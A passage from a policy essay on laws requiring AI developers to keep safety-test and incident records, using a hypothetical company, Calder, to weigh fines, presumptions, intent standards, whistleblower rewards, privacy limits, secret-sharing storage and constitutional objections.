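Europe's fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover is a much more serious threat. If Calder's turnover is $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, enough to deter the destruction of records worth up to about $257 million. That is still too low here, as Calder would need a turnover of about $62 billion for a 3% fine to reach the necessary $1.87 billion. A start-up with $100 million in assets has little reason to fear a billion-dollar fine more than a $100 million one, since either would take everything it has.

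A fine can encourage safer products even if it doesn't stop a company from destroying records. Sanchirico pointed out that a company with a dangerous design is more likely to end up with evidence worth destroying, so it expects to pay more in fines and concealment costs. The fine therefore works like a tax on dangerous designs. At a 30% chance of detection, a $600 million fine adds $180 million to the expected cost of a design that Calder would have to cover up, compared with $300,000 for a $1 million fine.

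### Does a daily fine stop when the record is gone?

Daily fines work best when the offender can end the violation. From January, New York will be able to fine large developers $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosures about matters such as their owners, according to PolicyRisk, and a developer can stop the fine by filing a correct disclosure. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

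If Calder destroys its only copy of the transcripts, it can't end the violation. A court might count the deletion as one violation or as a new one each day, as under the FRONTIER Act. If Calder had to keep the transcripts for ten years and the penalty were $1 million a day, under the daily count it could owe $3.65 billion for deleting them on the first day but only $365 million for deleting them with a year left. The loss to the hospitals might be the same in both cases.

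A large fixed fine for the deletion, plus a daily fine until the developer reports it, would be more sensible. Calder could then always stop the daily fine by admitting the deletion.

### Covering up the cover-up

Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime implies that a government can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. Sanchirico (2006) objected in *Detection Avoidance* that heavy fines also encourage people to hide what they did. If the government punishes the hiding, offenders have more reason to hide that too.

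If Calder is caught destroying records, it faces the fine and the original $800 million in expected liability. Reducing the chance of detection by one percentage point therefore saves it about $8 million on average with a $1 million fine, and almost $27 million with a $1.87 billion fine. Some developers will destroy records despite the larger fine, and they will spend more on wiping the deletion logs and rehearsing an innocent explanation.

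Sanchirico gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which an investor sued for helping with a fraud at the appliance maker Sunbeam. A Florida judge ordered the bank to produce emails, and it held some back. She then ordered it to produce documents about its failure to comply, and it held back 125 of those.

In theory, a legislature could solve the problem by punishing each layer of concealment more severely than the last, but US practice has been the reverse. Under the federal sentencing guidelines in 2006, a typical first offender faced about 18 months in prison for obstruction and about six more months for obstructing the resulting case.

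Sanchirico would keep the penalties but put more effort into making it less useful to destroy records. Keeping a run register and a copy of each test's codes outside the company would do this, because Calder would gain much less from deleting a test that outsiders already knew about.

### Presuming the worst

Because of Morgan Stanley's conduct, the Florida judge made the bank prove that it had not helped with the fraud. When more failures came to light, she told the jury to accept as established that the bank had helped. The jury awarded the investor more than $1.4 billion, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2007 because of problems with the proof of damages.

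An AI law could create a similar presumption. If Calder couldn't produce the transcripts of a test, a court would presume that the model had crossed the danger threshold unless Calder proved otherwise. This penalty is better than a fine because it grows with the amount at stake in the lawsuit, so a legislature doesn't have to guess in advance how much a record will be worth.

An ordinary adverse inference is too weak to deter Calder by itself. If it only restores the 60% chance of losing, Calder is no worse off for destroying the transcripts, even if it is caught. A presumption that makes Calder certain to lose is much stronger, but at a 30% chance of detection, destruction still saves Calder an expected $320 million. Without a fine, the presumption deters Calder only if the chance of detection is at least 50%.

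A presumption also needs an exception for honest losses. Calder should be able to rebut the presumption with surviving records or by letting an independent evaluator test the stored weights.

### Intent, recklessness or strict liability

A legislature also has to decide what the government must prove about the developer's state of mind. An intent standard requires proof that the developer destroyed the record to keep it from someone. A recklessness standard requires proof that the developer knowingly ignored a serious risk of losing the record. Strict liability requires proof only that the record is missing.

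| What happened to the March transcripts | Intent | Recklessness | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager had them deleted to hide the 54% | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Managers knew a 90-day timer would delete them and left it on | Usually not liable | Liable | Liable |
| An engineer deleted the wrong folder, and the backup turned out to be faulty | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
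| Floods destroyed both of Calder's data centres | Not liable | Not liable | Liable, unless the law makes an exception |

Requiring proof of intent is the fairest standard for a severe penalty, but it makes deterrence much weaker. Suppose officials notice 30% of deletions and can prove intent in a third of those. If both the fine and the adverse inference require that proof, Calder faces only a 10% chance of punishment, and the fine needed to deter it rises to $7.2 billion.

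Intent can also be hard to prove, even with an incriminating email. In 2004 a jury convicted the investment banker Frank Quattrone of obstruction. He knew that a grand jury was investigating his firm when he endorsed a colleague's email telling staff to "clean up those files". An appeals court held that the evidence was sufficient but threw out the conviction because the judge gave the jury faulty instructions on intent. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

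Strict liability avoids this problem, but a billion-dollar fine for a faulty backup would be absurd. A much smaller fine would be enough, because accidental losses are cheap to prevent. A second copy of a million transcripts costs about $2,400 for ten years at the storage prices assumed earlier. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 30%, the copy pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a loss by 0.8 percentage points.

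The best rule would therefore combine the standards. Any loss would bring a modest fine, except in disasters that reasonable backups could not have survived. Reckless loss would bring a fine set as a percentage of turnover, and intentional destruction would bring the harshest penalties. The 90-day timer would count as recklessness, which is important because an automatic schedule is the easiest way to lose a bad result without anyone ordering its deletion.

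### Making an executive sign

Calder's shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company. The manager who ordered the deletion may have protected her bonus and left long before anyone notices. A $1 million fine would barely affect Calder, but it could deter the manager if she had to pay it herself and the law barred Calder from reimbursing her.

The law could establish who is responsible by requiring a senior executive to sign a certificate every three months stating that the run register is complete, that the company still holds every transcript it has to keep, and that any exceptions are on an attached list. An executive who knowingly submitted a false certificate to a federal agency could be charged with making a false statement, and prosecutors would not have to prove why the files had disappeared.

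US public companies have had a similar system for their financial reports since 2002. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for falsely certifying accounts under the new law. Sanchirico notes that 17 of Scrushy's subordinates pleaded guilty and more than a dozen testified for the government, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a civil case found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. Civil penalties require less proof than criminal ones, so they would be a useful addition.

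Certification has a limited effect on an executive who deliberately avoids learning whether the records were kept. The law should require her to check before she signs, for example by having someone retrieve a random sample of transcripts.

### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know that a record existed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined the reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in detection, which did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

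If whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 30% to 60%, the fine needed to deter Calder would fall from $1.87 billion to about $530 million. Sanchirico adds that destroying records becomes less useful when employees secretly keep copies to bargain with prosecutors. Secret copies of transcripts that show how to attack a computer network would be dangerous. With a run register, employees wouldn't need copies, because they could give the regulator the number of the missing test.

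The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. At the same rates, a $1 million AI fine would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which is little for an engineer who may earn more than that in a year and could lose her career. Low caps on fines therefore also reduce whistleblowers' rewards, unless the state pays a fixed sum.

Current state laws focus on protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 prohibits developers from stopping certain employees from reporting a danger to public health or safety or a violation of the Act, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A whistleblower is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, and developers must annually remind employees who handle serious safety risks of their rights (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

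However, the California Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which could leave out people at outside testing firms. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. An engineer who reports the deletion of the March transcripts also has a weaker claim to protection if the deletion was legal. A clear retention duty would strengthen her claim even if the fine for breaking it were small.

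### Suspending the model

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also ban developers from deploying a model while they are out of compliance. If Calder 3 brings in $10 billion a year, Calder would lose about $27 million in sales each day of a suspension, and the losses would reach $1.87 billion in about ten weeks.

A suspension has a safety purpose too. If the only evidence that a model is safe has disappeared, a regulator has good reason to keep it off the market until someone repeats the test. But hospitals and other businesses may depend on the model, as cancer patients depended on drugs from Intas. Delaying the developer's next release would do less harm to existing customers. Neither measure would have much effect on a developer that destroys the records of a model it has already retired.

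### The case against severe penalties

If losing a record could cost a company billions and keeping too many costs it little, the company will keep everything, including temporary files, duplicates and private conversations that it ought to delete. Investigators will then have to search through them. A clear list of records that developers may safely delete would reduce this problem.

Severe penalties also create work for lawyers. Sanchirico counts the money companies spend designing and monitoring retention policies as a loss to society, because they could have spent it making better products. At Calder, engineers might need legal approval before clearing a full disk or repairing a broken test. Managers might send every awkward message through a lawyer, hoping to keep it privileged.

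Some of the behaviour would also shift to forms the law cannot punish. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* models a government that can punish some ways of avoiding detection but not others, such as never creating the evidence, and shows that deterring the punishable ways does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall. At Calder, this applies more to staff messages than to transcripts.

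The punishment may also fall on the wrong people. The audit trail identifies the engineer who runs the delete command, but a manager's vague spoken instruction to do so may leave no record. If the engineer faces a severe penalty, she also has a strong reason to stay silent about the manager. A law could reduce this risk by fining only the company and the certifying executive for accidental or reckless losses, and by protecting any employee who promptly reports an order to delete records.

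## Which rights and risks limit what must be kept?

The usual objections do not rule out a duty to keep the transcripts and scores of safety tests. Most tests involve no members of the public, and the US Constitution gives companies little protection against requirements to keep business records. But privacy law limits how long a developer can keep users' conversations, and security concerns may justify deleting some model weights. Free-speech law also limits a US legislature's power to make developers write and publish opinions.

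### Users' conversations and the GDPR

The records of Calder's March hacking test contain almost no personal data apart from the names of engineers and reviewers. But the incident log on the user who took a dangerous dose would include her conversation with the chatbot, and perhaps her illnesses and other medicines.

If she lived in Europe, the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would protect her. Under its storage limitation principle, a company may keep data that identifies people for no longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so Calder would have to choose one and justify it. Calder would also need a lawful basis for keeping the data, such as a legal obligation to keep it.

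The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* and the EU's version also let people ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it for its original purpose. According to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a company can refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, carry out scientific research or deal with legal claims. A retention law can therefore override a request for erasure.

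However, the obligation has to come from European law. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing* describes the exception as covering a "Union or Member State legal obligation". If California required Calder to keep incident logs for ten years and a user in France asked it to erase hers, Calder could not rely on the Californian duty. The exception for legal claims would help once her family had threatened to sue, but it is a poor basis for keeping a million conversations because some might matter later.

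California could avoid the conflict by exempting data that foreign law requires a developer to erase. The EU could add a retention period for incident logs to its AI Act, which doesn't say whether developers must keep whole conversations. Either legislature should limit the duty to conversations linked to a logged incident, which would avoid a privacy dispute like the one over the order to save ChatGPT users' deleted chats.

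### What pseudonymisation can and cannot solve

Pseudonymisation means replacing names, account numbers and similar details with codes, and storing the key separately. An engineer could then study an incident without learning who was hurt. If a court later needed the person's identity, someone with the key could find it.

Pseudonymised logs usually remain personal data for Calder, because Calder can reverse the pseudonymisation. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people in it. This makes it easier for an outside company to store the logs.

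Codes do not protect a user whose conversation identifies her, such as one who tells a chatbot that she is the only midwife on a small island. Calder could delete that sentence, but other personal details may be evidence. Her weight and her other medicines could affect whether the recommended dose was dangerous, so removing them would protect her privacy but weaken her lawsuit.

Erasure also seems to conflict with tamper-evident logs, which exist to expose deletions. A Merkle tree can allow erasure if Calder adds a random number to each conversation before hashing it. To erase a conversation, Calder would delete it and its random number but keep the hash, so the root would still match. The log would also need to record the date of and reason for each erasure. Otherwise, Calder could invent privacy requests to delete bad results.

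### Archives that attract thieves

Records of successful red-teaming contain working attacks. Some become harmless once software companies fix the flaws, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous for decades. Keeping old model weights is also risky. The March version of Calder's model predates its refusal training, so a thief would not need a jailbreak to misuse it.

There are three main ways to store this material:

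| Method | What a thief could get | If Calder deletes its own files |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage at Calder | Encrypted files, and the contents if the thief also finds the key | The evidence is gone |
| Deposit with a third party | Whatever the third party can read | The evidence survives |
| A fingerprint held outside Calder | Nothing useful | The evidence is gone, but outsiders can show that it existed |

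A fingerprint of the records is the safest option, but it preserves no evidence. Depositing the records with an outside company preserves the evidence, but a company storing every developer's most dangerous transcripts would be a better target for attackers than any one developer.

Combining the methods works better. Calder could encrypt the transcripts, deposit the encrypted copy with a storage company, and split the key so that no single organisation can open it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Software picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each organisation one point on it. Calder gets (1, 10), the regulator gets (2, 13) and the storage company gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One point alone is useless, because lines through it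 can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single point gives no clue at all.)

A thief who broke into the storage company would get an encrypted file and one point. The regulator and the storage company could still open the deposit if Calder deleted its own copy and refused to help, or if Calder went out of business and its part of the key disappeared, as the key to the Theranos database did.

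Weights are harder to protect because someone has to decrypt them to run the model. But Calder already guards the weights of its current models, which are usually more valuable to a thief. A competent thief can also often train those models to stop refusing harmful requests. Keeping an old version therefore adds less risk than it may seem, if Calder guards it equally well. For an exceptionally dangerous version, the law could let a regulator approve deletion after an independent evaluator has tested the model and deposited the transcripts.

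### Sending a test through the lawyers

Besides attorney–client privilege, US law offers work-product protection, which covers documents a party prepares because it expects litigation. Both let Calder withhold a document from an opponent in court, but neither gives it a right to destroy one. A retention law could therefore require Calder to keep and list privileged documents, and let a judge decide who may read them.

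A dispute over a data breach at the bank Capital One tested whether a company can withhold an investigator's report because a law firm directed the work. In January 2019 the bank renewed an arrangement for Mandiant, a security company, to investigate any breaches. It confirmed a breach in July and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The three then signed a letter under which Mandiant would do the same work but take direction from the law firm and send its report there. When customers sued, Capital One refused to give them the report.

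In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that the law protected Mandiant's report from disclosure only if litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it and Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report anyway. Capital One easily met the first condition but failed the second. The letter and the January agreement set out an identical scope of work. The bank had paid Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense and relabelled later payments as legal costs. About 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant had received the report. In June 2020 the court ordered Capital One to hand it over.

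Capital One argued that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping a security firm on call. The court replied that companies could protect a legal investigation by using a different firm, scope of work or team. It cited a case in which the retailer Target had run one investigation into how a breach happened and a separate one for its lawyers.

Calder tests every new model for hacking ability, so the March transcripts would exist whether or not anyone expected a lawsuit. Addressing them to a lawyer would not change why they were made. If, after the attack on the hospital, Calder's lawyers asked a separate team to assess how the company could defend itself, a court would probably protect that analysis, but it would not protect the underlying facts. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that a company cannot hide a fact by telling it to its lawyer, so Calder would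 still have to say how many of the 200 attempts succeeded if asked.

A retention law would make this kind of rerouting even less useful. If the law requires an incident report, Calder has to write it with or without a lawsuit, so the report fails the second part of the test.

### Can a company refuse to incriminate itself?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves in criminal cases. Companies do not have this right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court heard the case of Randy Braswell, who ran two small companies in Mississippi. His wife and mother were directors but had no authority over the business. When a grand jury demanded the companies' books, he argued that the act of handing them over would incriminate him personally.

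The justices ruled against him, five to four. A company's records belong to the company, however small it is, and the person who holds them does so on its behalf. But prosecutors may not use the fact that this person handed them over as evidence against that person individually. Calder's executives would therefore have to produce the March transcripts even if they might go to prison as a result.

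According to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025), federal appeals courts disagree about whether the collective entity doctrine covers former employees. In some parts of the country, an engineer who took copies of evaluation transcripts when she quit might be able to refuse to hand them over.

A lone developer who has never set up a company has more protection than a company does, but a retention law would remove much of it. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), officials prosecuted a fruit wholesaler for breaking wartime price controls, using sales records that the rules required him to keep. The Supreme Court held that the privilege for private papers does not extend to records a valid regulation requires people to keep. It quoted a warning to the Senate that people could otherwise evade the controls "by the simple device of failing to keep records".

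The majority in *Shapiro* accepted that there must be limits but did not specify them. Justice Felix Frankfurter objected in dissent that Congress could now strip almost any business record of protection by ordering people to keep it. In 1968 the Court refused to apply *Shapiro* to tax rules for gamblers, partly because those rules were aimed at people already suspected of crimes. A law that covers every AI developer above a certain size, and requires them to keep records their software already makes, is much closer to the rules for fruit wholesalers in *Shapiro*.

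### Inspection on demand

The Constitution also restricts how officials can inspect the records. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (Sotomayor, 2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the inspection rule was unconstitutional because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

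The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and Sotomayor stressed that the ruling did not call that duty into question. To inspect them, an officer could issue a subpoena, usually a short form, which the owner could ask a judge to cancel. An officer who suspected that the owner would tamper with the register could guard it until the hearing.

A few industries get less protection because the government has long supervised them closely. In 45 years, the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A legislature could argue that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as a scrapyard, but the industry is too new to have been supervised for long. An AI law should therefore let Calder contest a demand before it has to comply, and again before the regulator and the storage company combine their parts of the key. A copy of the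 encrypted file held outside Calder would protect the records while it does so, as the officer guarding the register does.

### Keeping a record and publishing one

The most unsettled constitutional objection concerns free speech. A law that makes a company publish something compels speech, and the courts may strike it down. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other kinds of content. The state defended the law as a transparency measure, but Judge Milan Smith concluded that the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on bitterly disputed political subjects. The state therefore had to meet the strictest constitutional test, which it did not claim to pass.

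A duty to keep transcripts only stops Calder from deleting what its software has already written. It does not make Calder say anything to anyone. The same is true of the warning that the head of testing chose to write, which Calder would also have to keep.

A duty to create new documents is more vulnerable to legal challenge, even if only officials read them. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes an August 2024 ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, that blocked a California requirement to prepare reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. Calder could cite that case against a rule requiring it to explain why it excluded a test attempt or released a model. The state would answer that explaining a product test is very different from giving an opinion about what children should read. The state would probably win on excluded attempts, where the explanation is mostly factual, and have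 more difficulty defending a requirement to write a memo on why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Courts seem to be making a similar distinction in other cases. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advise legislators to ask companies for facts, not judgments. They describe xAI's challenge to California's law on disclosing training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to block the law but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually, and the company appealed.

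On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit left in place California's requirement that large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The court found that the First Amendment probably bars the state from requiring them to report the emissions of suppliers and customers or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) called the ruling "a partial victory" for the business groups that sued.

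Calder's 108 successes in 200 attempts are like a company's emissions, since Calder can count them. A published forecast of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like a climate-risk report. That similarity threatens the disclosure duties in California's and New York's AI laws more than a retention duty. If the courts struck down some of those disclosure duties, the stored records would matter more, because officials could still subpoena them.

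### Small and open-weight developers

A retention duty would be unfair to a student who trains a small model on a rented computer, so the law needs a threshold. California usually bases its thresholds on revenue. Smith notes that the social media law exempted companies earning less than $100 million a year, and the climate-risk law applied to those earning more than $500 million, the same figure as in the state's rules for large AI developers. But a revenue threshold could miss a start-up that trains a dangerous model before it has any customers.

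A threshold based on computing power avoids that problem. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Newer chips will lower that figure, but a developer that can pay close to that much can afford to store its transcripts. The threshold should count the whole corporate group, so that Calder can't avoid the rule by moving its testing to a small subsidiary. The rule should also cover records that outside testers make for Calder.

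Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run cannot log incidents on other people's computers, so the duty should cover only the records they make and the reports they receive. A released model is easier for them to preserve, because many others have copies and a hash shows which copies are genuine. They would still have to store the unreleased versions they tested.

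Retention periods also need adjusting for developers who publish their models' weights. A requirement to keep records until ten years after a model's last use would never expire, because nobody can tell when people have stopped using a downloaded model. The period should start on the day the developer publishes the weights.

### Mergers and bankruptcy

If another company merges with Calder, it normally takes on Calder's legal duties. A company that buys only the weights and the computers usually doesn't. In a third kind of deal, the buyer hires the staff and licenses the technology, as Microsoft did with the start-up Inflection in 2024. The old company keeps the records but may have few people left who understand them. The law should make the transfer or deposit of the records a condition of any sale or exclusive licence of a covered model.

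Bankruptcy puts evaluation records at particular risk because fines no longer deter a bankrupt company. The trustee who sells the company's assets can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The Supreme Court limited that power in 1986, when it held that a trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic waste if doing so violated state safety laws. It is unclear whether a court would treat old evaluation records the same way.

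Congress has dealt with this problem for hospitals. If a bankrupt healthcare business can't afford to store patients' records for as long as the law requires, the trustee must advertise that patients have a year to claim them, try to contact each patient, and then offer unclaimed records to federal agencies before destroying them. An AI law could require a similar offer to the regulator, but the regulator should have to accept the records, whereas the agencies in the hospital rule can refuse them. It would be simpler to make developers pay for ten years of outside storage in advance, while they have money.

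### Which objections could defeat the duty?

Only privacy and security can justify destroying evidence. Privilege and the constitutional rules determine who can read a record or whether the developer must publish it, and the cost to small companies determines who has to comply. A law that required developers to keep every user's conversation for ten years should fail, and in Europe it probably would. A law that required them to store every dangerous set of weights without exception should also fail.

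Neither objection gives Calder a good reason to delete the transcripts of its March hacking test, which contain no users' data and which it can encrypt. The same goes for the records of its January chatbot red-teaming, in which the testers invented the patients. The poisoned user's conversation does contain a real user's data, so Calder should replace her name with a code and keep the conversation until her lawsuit and any investigation are over and the retention period has ended. Calder should then erase it if she asks.
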